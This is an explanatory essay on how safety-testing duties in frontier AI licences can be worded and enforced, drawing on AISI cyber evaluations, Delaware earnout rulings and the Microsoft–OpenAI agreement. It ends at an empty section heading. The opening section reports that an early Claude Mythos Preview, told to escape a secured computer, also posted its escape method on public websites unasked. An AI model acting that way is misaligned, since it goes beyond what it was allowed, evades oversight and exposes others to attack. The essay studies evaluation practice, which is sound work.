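# How safety-evaluation duties in frontier AI model licences can be specified and enforced

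## What a licence can ask a developer to test

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Its developer does not know in advance everything it will be able to do. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues for public oversight partly because dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and developers can miss them. Developers therefore run safety evaluations, which are structured tests of whether a model can or will do something dangerous and whether its safeguards hold.

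Much of this testing began as a voluntary practice. A licence can make it a duty. Specifying that duty is hard, partly because testing methods change faster than contracts and statutes, and partly because the developer usually knows more about its model than the people who check the tests.

Testing what a model can do requires different methods from testing what it will do. In a capability evaluation, testers give the model a dangerous task in a sealed environment and record how far it gets. In a behavioural evaluation, they watch for actions that nobody requested. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, ran a behavioural evaluation on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026. A simulated user told the model to break out of a secured computer and send the researcher a message. The model did so, then posted details of its method on several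 obscure public websites, which it had not been told to do.

### One test from setup to result

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), is a good short example of a capability evaluation. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. The testers gave Mythos Preview access to the network, told it to attack, and allowed it ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). It took over the network in three attempts and completed an average of 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time.

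AISI concluded from this only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once somebody had given it a way in. The simulated network had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. The model also failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents industrial control equipment. But it got stuck on the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial systems.

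A few weeks later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer saved version of the same model finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

The result also depends on how much effort testers put into elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability, for example with tools, fine-tuning (extra training for the purpose) or more computing time. AISI limits each task in a separate set of shorter tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models across years, and it says that this understates what the models can do. On the simulated networks, performance was still rising even at 100 million tokens. A low score can therefore reflect a weak model or too little elicitation, and the score alone does not show which. This is much of the reason an evaluation duty is difficult to draft.

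### Contracts and permissions

The word "licence" covers two legal instruments. One is a private contract in which a company grants another company rights in a model, such as the right to host it or build products on it. If the developer breaches a testing duty in such a contract, the other party can sue, or can end the contract where the terms allow. Outsiders, who would include nearly all the victims of a cyber-attack, ordinarily cannot enforce the duty.

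The other instrument is a government permission to build or release a model, which the public authority enforces. Anderljung and his co-authors, who included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, sketched a scheme in which a developer would need a licence to release a frontier model widely, and would keep it only while it could show that it met safety standards, much as a drug company must test a drug before selling it. They thought developing a model might also require a licence, since thieves can steal a model before release and companies use their models internally long before the public does. A regulator could publicly name developers that break the rules, fine them, bar them from the market or revoke their licences. It would need information to use these powers, so it would also need authority to demand documents, inspect sites and require audits. Anderljung and his co-authors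 reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities and warned that rules made too early could lock in immature methods.

The developer usually grants the licence when it is a contract, but holds it when it is a regulator's permission. A commercial partner enforcing the contract may want the model on sale as soon as possible and be reluctant to enforce tests that delay it. A regulator has no such stake, but it may lack the expertise to recognise a weak test.

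### Four ways to word the duty

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, sorts regulations by whether they command a means or an end, and whether they target one contributor to a problem or the whole problem. The four resulting designs are prescriptive rules, performance standards, management-based rules and general duties backed by liability. Three of the wordings below fit his scheme fairly well, but the duty to try to a stated degree, which contract lawyers use routinely, has no category of its own.

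The most concrete option is to name the test:

> Before release, the Developer shall run the model ten times on The Last Ones, with 100 million tokens per attempt, and shall report the number of steps completed each time.

Anyone with the logs can check whether the developer did this. The clause doesn't say which tools the model gets or which saved version the developer must test, and AISI's two rounds of results suggest how much the version can matter. A drafter can specify both, along with the other settings that a full specification needs. Extra detail will not help if the model is dangerous in a way that a test on this network would miss, such as in attacks on a company whose staff actively defend it. The Regulatory Review's *A System for Effective Rule Design*, a summary of Coglianese's scheme, notes that prescriptive rules suit risks that regulated firms share and that stay relatively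 stable, but cyber capability in frontier models is hardly stable.

A drafter can instead require a result:

> The Developer shall not release a model that can take over a defended corporate network without human help.

This ban targets the harm directly and does not depend on any particular test. It leaves open how to measure the ability and what counts as "defended". AISI could not have said from its April evidence whether Mythos Preview fell under the ban. The ban also creates an incentive problem, because a developer that elicits the model's abilities poorly will not find the banned one and can release the model in the honest belief that it has complied.

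An efforts standard is a duty to try to a stated degree, as opposed to a duty to reach a result:

> The Developer shall use commercially reasonable efforts to find out before release whether the model can take over a defended corporate network without human help.

The wording still applies however testing methods change, and it does not penalise a developer that tested properly and missed something. But the clause does not specify how much testing is enough or whose practice to compare it with. In drug and device deals, courts have had to decide these questions after the event.

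Finally, the licence can oblige the developer to follow its own written process:

> The Developer shall write, publish and follow a framework that states how the Developer tests models for the ability to attack networks and what the Developer does when a model reaches the threshold.

California's Senate Bill 53 contains a duty of this form. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers, among other things, its thresholds for catastrophic risk. The obvious gap is that the framework itself may be weak. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research non-profit METR, compares twelve companies' policies. Nine of them set capability thresholds. Only seven include a commitment to elicit the model's full capabilities in testing; the five without one are those of Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA. If a clause required a company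 only to follow its own framework, the company could comply without ever having committed to thorough testing.

Coglianese and Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation*, concluded that rules about a firm's internal planning can work where firms differ and regulators find the results hard to monitor, conditions that roughly fit AI developers. But they also found that such rules involve the regulator closely in the firm's affairs, because "good management" is ambiguous. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, still prefer this approach for AI because they consider fixed barriers unrealistic for the technology.

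A licence can be more specific about some requirements than others. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend keeping evaluation requirements fairly general for now. The most general rule would require little more than "adequate methods" of testing. A slightly more specific one would say which kinds of capability to test, involve independent third parties and require developers to consider the results when deciding whether to release a model. A detailed protocol, they argue, could quickly become obsolete, and the people best able to elicit a model's abilities work for the company that built it, since the best techniques differ from model to model. They favour more specific rules for reporting, because governments know fairly well what information they want and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it.

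Their advice explicitly assumes close oversight. It also assumes that governments are poorly placed to specify evaluation methods, a premise that has weakened a little since 2024. In cyber-security at least, AISI has built its own difficult tests and got strong performance from a private company's model. It is less clear that many other governments could do the same, or that AISI could in every other field of risk.

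### Giving content to an efforts standard

"Commercially reasonable" means little without a standard of comparison. One option is peer benchmarking, which defines a duty by what other developers do. The clause might require "the efforts that developers of comparable models make at the time of release". The standard then rises automatically when the field improves, and published test reports provide some of the evidence. But the result depends heavily on which peers are chosen. A developer that skips full elicitation falls short if compared with the seven companies that METR credits with a commitment to it, but not if compared with the other five.

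Technical-risk adjustment is a term that raises or lowers the required effort according to the hazard, difficulty or uncertainty of the work. A drafter might add "having regard to the harm the model could cause and the difficulty of testing for it". These two factors can support opposite conclusions about further testing. A model that has just taken over an undefended network is more hazardous than its predecessor, which is a reason to test it against a defended one. But a realistic defended network is harder to build, and a developer short of time could cite that difficulty as a reason to stop. Unless the clause states whether each factor raises or lowers the required effort, the regulator and the developer can both cite it to support their positions.

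### How a duty loses its force

A licence duty is vague if two competent readers could disagree on whether the developer met it. Suppose a licence requires "adequate" cyber testing, and the developer gives its model 2.5 million tokens per task. One expert might call that adequate because AISI uses the same limit, while another might call it inadequate because AISI says on the same page that the limit understates what models can do.

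Competitive erosion occurs when a duty weakens because rivals do less and the standard, or the developer, follows them. For example, leading developers might all give outside testers six weeks with a new model, then cut this to one week under pressure to release. A clause benchmarked to peers' practice would then require only one week, without anyone having broken a contract.

Drift is a change over time in what a duty requires in practice, without a decision to change its purpose. It can happen without a race between companies or bad faith. For example, a developer required to run one named test may run it faithfully every year, even as its models become so capable that the test, once a serious examination, is only a formality.

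Cybench, a public benchmark that researchers released in 2024, consists of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic ran 35 of them on Mythos Preview, ten times each, and the model solved every challenge every time. Anthropic concluded that the benchmark was "no longer sufficiently informative" about frontier models. Once every strong model gets full marks, testers cannot use the scores to tell which model is more dangerous, a problem they call saturation.

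If a licence signed in 2024 only required the developer to run Cybench and report the score, the report would be useless for comparing new models by 2026. If the licence instead forbade release above a certain score, it would block every strong model from then on, regardless of how much danger each one added.

Models are outgrowing other cyber tests besides Cybench. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a frontier model can complete with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the length would grow roughly 34-fold during a two-year licence. AISI does not offer the trend as a forecast, and the two newest models in its May analysis had already exceeded it. One of them, Mythos Preview, solved the six longest tasks in the set on every attempt, even under a tight token limit. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach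 of novices* likewise found that capture-the-flag tests may be approaching saturation, and called for evaluations with active defenders. AISI is now building some. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), a private testing lab named Irregular released a new cyber benchmark in late June, and other groups are developing more. A developer whose licence contains a fixed list of tests has no duty to run these newer tests unless the licence also gives somebody the power to amend the list.

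## How courts read "commercially reasonable efforts" in drug and device deals

When a large company buys a small one whose main asset is an unfinished drug or device, the two sides rarely agree on what the product is worth. They often settle on an earnout, in which the buyer pays part of the price at once and promises the rest if the product reaches agreed milestones, such as clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The buyer then controls the work and could save hundreds of millions of dollars by abandoning the product, so the sellers ask it to promise "commercially reasonable efforts" to reach the milestones.

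A testing duty in a private model licence is much the same as a promise of "commercially reasonable efforts" in a drug or device deal. In both, a company promises costly technical work with an uncertain outcome for somebody else's benefit, and knows far more about that work than the party relying on the promise. Sellers in drug and device deals have sued over such promises often enough for judges to work out what the words require. *Earnouts* (Jenkins, 2024) reports that Delaware's Court of Chancery, which tries business disputes without a jury, dealt with earnouts at least four times in about a month in the late summer of 2024.

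The phrase "commercially reasonable efforts" has little fixed meaning on its own. In the first case below, the sellers read it as close to a duty of best efforts, while the buyer thought it required only good faith. Delaware courts have read similar words strictly in clauses about completing a merger, requiring a party to take all reasonable steps to close the deal. Unlike the duty of reasonable care in tort, which applies without any agreement, an efforts standard is set by the parties to the contract. Careful drafters therefore define it, and the outcome of all three cases depended on the definition.

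The definition has to say what to compare the buyer's efforts with. An inward-facing standard uses what the buyer usually does for its own similar products, while an outward-facing standard uses what comparable companies do or would do. Writing for the Delaware Supreme Court in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*, Justice LeGrow (2026) observed that inward-facing clauses usually favour the buyer. But she added that they can favour the seller when the buyer leads its industry and the clause refers to the products the buyer cares about most.

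### A reasonable company in the buyer's position

In 2010 the drug company Cephalon bought Ception for $250 million. Ception's only real asset was reslizumab, an antibody meant to treat a form of asthma and an inflammation of the oesophagus. The sellers would receive up to $200 million more for each disease if US and European regulators approved the drug to treat it. The contract gave Cephalon "complete discretion" over development but required it to use commercially reasonable efforts. It defined these as the efforts that a company with similar resources and expertise would make, with "due regard" to the work and money required.

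The asthma work succeeded, and the sellers received their $200 million for it. The oesophagus work was in trouble before the sale. A trial with 228 children and teenagers could not show that the drug relieved symptoms, because patients on a placebo also reported feeling better. Cephalon hired two former Ception employees and took three plans to the FDA, which rejected them all. Cephalon gave up in 2011 after spending more than $7.5 million. Teva, a larger company that bought Cephalon that October, never restarted the programme. One Teva manager wrote in an email that the disease was again scientifically viable, but that the $200 million milestone payment might be the "killer".

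The sellers sued in 2018. Early in the case the judge, Vice Chancellor Glasscock, suggested that he might compare Cephalon with real drug companies, and at trial the sellers offered six, including Amgen, GlaxoSmithKline and Takeda. The defendants replied that these companies had revenues of $14 billion to $48 billion, while Cephalon had $2.2 billion, and that they were developing different kinds of drug. In his ruling in *Himawan v. Cephalon, Inc.*, Glasscock (2024) abandoned the comparison as "unworkable" because no other company operated under the defendants' actual conditions.

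Glasscock asked instead whether a reasonable actor facing the same constraints and risks would go forward in its own self-interest. If so, the buyer had to go forward too. The reasonable actor could count every cost, including the milestone payments and the other projects it would have to forgo. The "killer" email therefore did not hurt the defendants' case. Glasscock found that even a company with Teva's resources would not have pursued the oesophagus treatment, so there was no breach and the sellers recovered nothing for it. He cited two other companies that had dropped drugs for the same disease after failed trials, but only to support a conclusion he had already reached.

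The burden of proof also mattered. The sellers pointed out that over six years Teva had set no budget, done no rigorous review and not regularly assessed the drug's other uses. Glasscock answered that the sellers had to prove these omissions commercially unreasonable, and had not. Under an evaluation clause modelled on this one, a licensee suing a developer would have to prove both that the developer skipped a test and that a sensible developer in its position would have run it. An outsider would find the second point hard to prove.

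The sellers complained that a duty forbidding only what is against the buyer's own interest hardly protects anyone else. Glasscock thought they had bargained for nothing more. On appeal, their lawyers argued in *Appellants' Opening Brief* (Soroko, Mack and colleagues, 2024) that he had turned an objective duty into one of subjective good faith. That is a slight overstatement, because a buyer who honestly but foolishly abandoned a profitable drug would breach the duty as Glasscock read it, but not a duty of good faith. Companies don't often abandon profitable drugs, though, so the extra protection is small. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in *Himawan v. Cephalon, Inc.* (2025), in a short order that adopted the reasons in Glasscock's 2018 and 2024 opinions and added none of its own.

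This reading would be dangerous for a testing duty, because a developer whose rival is about to launch has an obvious commercial interest in cutting its tests short and could cite that interest in its defence.

### Reasons that belong to one company

The second clause also measured the buyer against other companies, but the buyer lost. Alexion bought Syntimmune in 2018 for its antibody for autoimmune diseases. It paid $400 million upfront and promised up to $800 million more, tied to eight milestones. For seven years it had to use the efforts "typically used" by biopharmaceutical companies of similar size and scope for similar products. The definition, which Jenkins reproduces, lets such a company consider technical matters such as safety, efficacy and the likelihood of success, along with the regulatory structure, patents, competition and expected profit. It ends with a catch-all for other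 factors that similar companies typically consider.

Zurn (2024), in *Shareholder Representative Services LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc.*, describes a programme that was set back early when much of the drug supply was contaminated and the pandemic then halted trials. In April 2020 Alexion moved a large part of the programme's money to other drugs because it had told investors it would launch ten products by 2023. In July 2021 AstraZeneca bought Alexion, having promised $500 million a year in savings from the merger. Within three weeks Alexion paused a trial that was due to dose its first patient the following week. It ended the programme that December.

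Like Glasscock, Vice Chancellor Zurn had no real company to compare with, so she asked what a hypothetical similar company would typically have done. She concluded that ending the programme breached the contract. Ervine (2024), in a later *Earnouts* post that draws on an analysis by the law firm Sidley, attributes the different outcomes partly to the drafting. The "due regard" wording in the Cephalon contract allowed the buyer's own circumstances to be considered. Alexion's contract based the standard on what similar companies typically do, and a similar company would not have had Alexion's ten-product target or AstraZeneca's promised savings. The facts differed too, since reslizumab had failed a trial and Alexion's antibody had no clear failure.

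A drafter can copy this distinction directly. If a licence requires the testing that "developers of comparable models typically carry out", a developer cannot justify a shortened test by citing a launch date it has promised investors or savings it owes a new parent company. If the clause instead refers to a reasonable developer in this developer's position, the developer probably can use those reasons. Both clauses are outward-facing and easy to confuse.

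Alexion said it stopped mainly because of technical risk, citing early data from a trial in healthy volunteers. Zurn found that the data showed features that were typical of this class of drug and had appeared in the antibody's earlier results, yet Alexion began to describe them as new and unexpected. A monkey's death in a separate study then raised a safety question. Further investigation confirmed that the death did not point to a danger in humans, and two experts, one of them from AstraZeneca, saw no safety concern in the trial data. Zurn found that Alexion had already decided to stop by then. Goodwin (2025), a law firm, reports that Alexion's internal models had cut the drug's estimated chance of success from 30 to 10 per cent for one disease and from 34 to 10 per cent for another.

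A developer's internal estimate that its model is unlikely to have a dangerous ability is the same kind of evidence, and is just as easy to revise when a launch is near. Zurn could test Alexion's estimate because she had a trial record of more than 3,400 exhibits, including earlier results on the same drug. A licence that lets technical risk reduce the duty therefore needs to require the developer to keep records of how it judged that risk, and preferably let an outsider read them before any lawsuit.

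Zurn awarded $130 million for the first milestone, which she found the drug had reached. For the others, in June 2025, the Delaware Court of Chancery used an expected-value method, which weights each lost payment by the probability that the milestone would have been met. The result was $180.9 million plus interest, compared with the $755 million the sellers had asked for, according to Montgomery (2025), in *Chancery Tags AstraZeneca Unit For $180M 'Expectation' Loss*.

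### The buyer's own practice as the measure

Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought the surgical-robot maker Auris Health in 2019. It paid $3.4 billion in cash and agreed to pay up to $2.35 billion more if Auris's robots reached ten milestones, eight for FDA clearances and two for sales. J&J promised to pursue the eight regulatory milestones with efforts consistent with its "usual practice" for "priority medical device products" of similar commercial potential and at a similar stage. The contract listed ten factors J&J could consider. It also forbade J&J to act with the intention of avoiding a payment, or to base a decision on the cost of making one, which Teva had been free to consider.

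The comparison that Glasscock had been unable to make was fairly easy here. Only one J&J product fitted the description, an orthopaedic robot called Velys. J&J's own records showed that the Velys teams had aggressive timelines and cash bonuses for quick FDA clearance.

J&J treated iPlatform, Auris's main surgical robot, very differently. Within days of buying Auris, it set up a contest between iPlatform and Verb, a robot it had been developing with an Alphabet subsidiary. Over 25 days, eight surgeons performed seven demanding procedures on the two machines, and more than 80 Auris staff left their planned work to prepare an early prototype. iPlatform won, and J&J then decided to combine the two projects. It moved more than 200 Verb employees onto the team, although its own forecast showed that combining the projects would cause a year's delay. It insisted on starting with a complex gastric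 bypass instead of the simple operations Auris had planned, and it later replaced the staff bonuses for reaching the contract's milestones. When the chief executive asked why the combined project looked less valuable than the two separate ones, the chief financial officer replied that the figure improved after considering what would happen to the milestone payments.

The Court of Chancery found that the contest alone was a breach. J&J pointed out that it had spent $2.25 billion on the programme, but the court replied that much of the money had gone to Verb and other projects, and that the duty concerned how J&J used its resources to reach the milestones. An AI developer could raise a similar defence by citing its total safety budget, and that defence should fail for the same reason.

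The Supreme Court upheld the finding of breach on 12 January 2026. The inward-facing clause gave the judge a real comparator, but it worked because J&J wanted Velys to succeed and so had treated it well. The case therefore does not show that inward-facing clauses work better in general. Under a licence that required "the testing the Developer usually gives its most capable models", a developer would be in breach if it singled out one model for weak testing, but not if it tested all its models badly or lowered its usual practice for every model at once.

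The trial court had calculated damages by multiplying each lost iPlatform payment by the chance of success that the parties had assumed before the merger. It awarded 75 per cent of $400 million for the first milestone and 80 per cent of a combined $750 million for the other five, or $900 million in all. The sellers got nothing for the two sales milestones, because they could not prove that J&J's breach had caused the missed sales. With a fraud award and interest, the judgment came to just over $1 billion. The Supreme Court removed the award for the first milestone, which was $300 million before interest, and sent the case back for the judge to recalculate the total.

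The fraud award, about $61 million, survived. J&J's chief executive had described one milestone for Monarch, Auris's lung robot, as highly certain. He did not mention that a patient had died in a related J&J study or that the FDA had opened an inspection. J&J had disclaimed reliance on statements outside the contract, but Auris had not, so the sellers could sue over what the chief executive had told them. A company that signs a general disclaimer like J&J's when licensing a model may lose its claim over whatever the developer said about safety tests during the negotiations.

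### When the named route closes

The $300 million depended on one term in the Auris contract. All eight regulatory milestones required "510(k) premarket notification", and none mentioned De Novo, the FDA's other route to market for devices of low or moderate risk. Under the 510(k) route, a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, known as the predicate. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device that have no suitable predicate, and it usually takes longer and needs more data.

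In August 2019, four months after the purchase, the FDA told the companies that first-generation robots like iPlatform could no longer use the 510(k) route. J&J's regulatory staff did not see this as a disaster. The company's analyses projected a delay of about sixty days, and Auris had built a five-month margin into the first deadline. J&J nevertheless wrote all the milestones down to zero in April 2020, for a one-quarter gain of about $984 million. Its executives told Auris employees that the milestones had been "canceled".

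The trial judge filled a gap in the clause using the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, which Delaware law reads into every contract. Among other things, the covenant allows a court to act when something happens that the parties neither dealt with nor could have foreseen, by supplying the term they would reasonably have expected when they signed. The judge held that J&J should have sought De Novo approval for the first milestone and treated it as equivalent to the clearance the contract named.

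The Supreme Court reversed her on this point. LeGrow saw no gap to fill, because the parties could have written "regulatory approval" but chose a specific kind of clearance. In her view, other terms showed that they knew the FDA might change course. The factor list included "guidance or developments from the FDA", and the contract stated that some or all of the payments might never fall due. The FDA had also told Auris in October 2018 that the 510(k) route might be unavailable for iPlatform, and had announced plans to modernise that route. The sellers argued that everyone had thought 510(k) the only logical route. LeGrow answered that this concerned how likely the change was, but the covenant depends on whether the parties could have foreseen it.

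The two routes were nearly equal in cost and time for this robot, but that did not help the sellers either. LeGrow wrote that a small difference in burden does not change a requirement the parties had expressed clearly. She relied on an earlier case in which a partner had promised not to compete in "Cellular Service". The court in that case refused to extend the promise to a new class of mobile-phone licence, even though the federal regulator had created the class only after the parties signed.

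The sellers also argued that the contract required both sides to negotiate in good faith a replacement for any term that proved unenforceable. They raised this only in a footnote on appeal, so the court treated the argument as waived. It also doubted that such a negotiation was still possible so late. The court did not decide whether a renegotiation clause would help a party that invoked it promptly.

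The other five iPlatform milestones survived because they could still be met as written. Once iPlatform had De Novo approval for one use, it could serve as its own predicate and go through 510(k) for the rest. J&J's duty of effort therefore included seeking De Novo approval as a step towards the later milestones, even though that approval could not satisfy the first milestone in place of the 510(k) clearance the contract named.

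Consider a model licence with this clause:

> Before release, the Developer shall use commercially reasonable efforts to have the AI Security Institute test the model on The Last Ones.

Suppose the institute replaces that simulated network with one that has active defenders, which makes a better test and costs the developer no more. On LeGrow's reasoning, the licensee still could not insist on the new test, and the testing duty would end when the old test was retired. The clause names only one test, and anyone signing in 2026 can foresee that a cyber test may soon become obsolete, given what Anthropic has already published about Cybench.

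A saturated benchmark is worse for the licensee than a withdrawn one. A developer that runs a saturated benchmark and reports the score has complied with the clause, so the licensee cannot claim breach and a court has no gap in the contract to fill.

As a drafting remedy, Holmes, Halper and colleagues suggest in *Delaware Supreme Court's Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract* that parties define a milestone to include alternative or successor pathways. That works well for medical devices because one agency runs the pathways and tells a company which is open to it. No one has that authority over AI tests, and the makers of two rival benchmarks could each present theirs as the successor, so a licence would have to say who chooses the replacement. It would also help to define the developer's duty by the question the test is meant to answer, such as whether the model can take over a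 defended network, and to name the test as one way of answering it. The duty would then resemble J&J's duty on the later milestones, which still applied after the regulatory route changed.

The covenant might also help when a licence leaves the choice of test to the developer. Delaware law requires a party with discretion under a contract to use it reasonably and in good faith, even where the contract calls that discretion absolute. A developer that picked a test it knew would reveal nothing might breach this requirement. But a licensee would be unwise to depend on the covenant, because Glasscock dismissed a claim under it in the Cephalon case before trial, and the Supreme Court affirmed that dismissal too. The result might also differ under the law of another state or country.

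### How a list of factors excuses effort

J&J defended its conduct towards iPlatform mainly by citing the definition's ten factors, which included efficacy and safety, development risk, the difficulty of getting approval, competition and expected profit. It argued that any of these could outweigh the aim of reaching a milestone, and that the contest with Verb, for instance, was an inquiry into efficacy and development risk. LeGrow rejected this because the definition first set a level of effort, J&J's usual practice for priority devices, and only then allowed J&J to take the factors into account. If a factor could override that level, the word "priority" would have no effect. The factors let J&J choose among reasonable ways of reaching the milestones, but not act in ways that would predictably prevent them.

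Within that limit, technical risk can excuse a good deal, as it did with Monarch. One of its milestones depended on FDA clearance for a J&J catheter to destroy lung tissue. The sellers argued that J&J should have promptly started a new clinical study after the patient's death. J&J instead tried to persuade the FDA that no further study was necessary, but failed and missed the deadline. The trial judge called J&J's conduct flawed but found no breach of the efforts duty, and the Supreme Court cited her analysis with approval. The factors allowed J&J to weigh the product's regulatory status and the FDA's guidance, and persuading the FDA would have saved time.

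A developer could make a similar gamble in testing. Suppose it tries a cheap substitute for a realistic defended network, the results are inconclusive, and the release date arrives. A court might well excuse it under a list like J&J's. J&J's failure put no patient at risk, because it left Monarch without clearance for the new use, but the developer's would lead to the release of a model that nobody had tested properly, unless the licence separately forbade release without a result.

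In drug and device deals, a safety concern is generally a reason to do less, since a dangerous product is less worth developing. Copying the factors "efficacy, safety, likelihood of success and profitability" into an evaluation clause would therefore give the developer an argument for testing less just when the model looked dangerous. If the clause lists safety as a factor, it should state that greater danger calls for more testing, and it should probably leave out profitability.

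Another protection is a minimum that no factor can reduce. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Opines on the Meaning of "Commercially Reasonable Efforts"* (2024) offers model clauses for buyers and sellers. The clause favouring buyers measures their efforts against their own practice and lets them count the milestone payments as a cost. The clause favouring sellers measures the buyer's efforts against those of similar companies, excludes those payments, and can add a minimum, such as a number of sales staff. The firm also suggests minimums for spending or development staff. In an evaluation clause, the minimum might be a number of attempts per task, a token budget per attempt, or weeks of access for outside testers. A judge could apply it without deciding what a hypothetical developer would do. But any fixed number will become outdated, and a developer under pressure will tend to treat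 it as the target.

### Where the analogy fails

These duties all protect someone's money. The sellers bargained for a chance of being paid, and they knowingly accepted the risk that the buyer would stop work for a good business reason. Glasscock could therefore treat self-interest as a legitimate reason to stop. A buyer that stops developing a drug also gives up whatever the drug would have earned, so its interest at least partly coincides with the sellers'. A developer that stops testing a model gives up no such earnings. It can sell the model sooner, and much of the resulting risk falls on people who never signed the licence. "What a reasonable company would do in its own self-interest" is therefore a tolerable standard for deciding whether to stop developing a drug, but a poor one for deciding whether to stop testing a model.

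The contracts also did not have to keep patients safe, because the FDA decides separately whether a drug or device may be sold. Even if Alexion had made every effort its contract required, the FDA could still have refused approval if the antibody proved harmful. Where no regulator reviews an AI model before release, a private evaluation clause also has to provide some of that protection.

Damages are also a poor remedy for a skipped safety test. The Delaware judges could multiply a payment of known size by a probability. A licensee whose developer skipped a test has no such figure, and if nothing has gone wrong yet, it may struggle to prove any loss. If something does go wrong, most of the loss will probably fall on other people. Damages alone would therefore give a developer little reason to avoid a breach, so the licence needs a consequence that takes effect earlier, such as a bar on release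 until the test is complete.

Litigation is also slow. The Auris sellers sued in October 2020. The parties exchanged more than 1.5 million documents, spent 78 days questioning witnesses before trial and called 32 witnesses at trial. The Supreme Court ruled more than five years after the suit began, and the final sum still had to be calculated. The Cephalon case took almost seven years. In *Shareholder Representative Services, LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (Zurn, 2026), which also began in 2020, the court was still resolving claims about faulty drug materials in May 2026. Interest can make up for some of the delay in a milestone payment, but a ruling in 2031 that a developer should have tested a model more thoroughly before releasing it in 2026 would come too late to keep that model off the market.

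## Safety terms in the Microsoft–OpenAI model licence

Microsoft uses OpenAI's models and sells products built on them under the best-known private licence of frontier models. The public cannot read this licence, whereas the Delaware judges could read the disputed contracts in full. The two companies have published summaries of some terms, and press reports and a 2026 trial have added details about how the companies reviewed models for safety.

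### The terms on the public record

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. OpenAI's charter defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Reaching AGI would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026).

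The charter's definition gave no practical way to tell when OpenAI had reached AGI. Under a 2023 agreement that the companies never published, OpenAI would reportedly reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. That threshold is easier to check than the charter's wording, but it measures earning power. A model might be able to attack computer networks long before it could earn $100 billion, so a drafter who replaces a vague safety term with a number needs to choose one that tracks the danger.

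OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement with Microsoft on 28 October 2025. An independent expert panel would now verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would stay exclusive until then and last through 2032. They would include models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Microsoft's separate rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI.

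The companies amended the agreement again on 27 April 2026. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads that phrase as the end of the AGI clause. He is probably right about the payments and the exclusivity, which had both depended on AGI. In their identical announcements, the companies did not say whether AGI could still cut short Microsoft's research rights, and they did not mention guardrails or any other safety term.

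The rest of the contract is confidential, including any testing duties, the definitions and the rights to terminate. A stock market listing could eventually make it public, but OpenAI filed its paperwork confidentially in June 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*). ServerNews reported that by November only Anthropic was still waiting to list (*Anthropic арендовала у Microsoft ИИ-мощности ещё на $4,3 млрд*), so OpenAI's filing may stay confidential for some time.

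### Who decides what is "appropriate"

Guardrails are usually safeguards on a model in use, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests. Knowing whether a filter works requires testing it, so the October 2025 phrase may imply a duty to evaluate, but it does not clearly impose one. It is also unclear whether OpenAI must build the guardrails into the models it hands over or Microsoft must add them to its products.

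The public terms do not name anyone to judge whether the guardrails are appropriate. The expert panel's only announced task was to verify AGI. If the contract does not name anyone either, each company will judge for itself, and a court or arbitrator will decide only if there is a dispute.

The licence also sets no standard for judging what is "appropriate". The comparison could be with the law, other developers' practice, either company's own policies or the hazard of the particular model. A filter might match Microsoft's usual practice and still be far too weak for a model that can take over a corporate network. The contracts in the drug and device cases at least gave the judges a type of company or product to compare with.

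The published phrase could make guardrails a condition of the licence, a promise by Microsoft or an obligation on OpenAI, and the remedy depends on which it is. If they are a condition, Microsoft has no right to use a post-AGI model without them, and OpenAI could ask a court to stop the use as an infringement of its rights. If they are only a promise by Microsoft, OpenAI would more likely claim damages and would have to prove a loss. If OpenAI owes them, Microsoft could perhaps refuse the model, but it would then go without the product it wanted.

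Other parts of the announcement are more exact. OpenAI listed what counts as research and what does not, down to model weights and fine-tuning code. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI itself before any declaration of AGI, limits based on computing power would apply to its models. The full contract may define guardrails just as carefully, since the announcement is only a summary, but Bing users and regulators cannot rely on a definition that only the companies can read.

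As publicly worded, the phrase also covered only models developed after AGI. It did not apply to models that fell short of AGI, however dangerous, and these included every model on sale when the companies signed. If the April amendment abolished the AGI determination altogether, the guardrails term may no longer have a trigger.

### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

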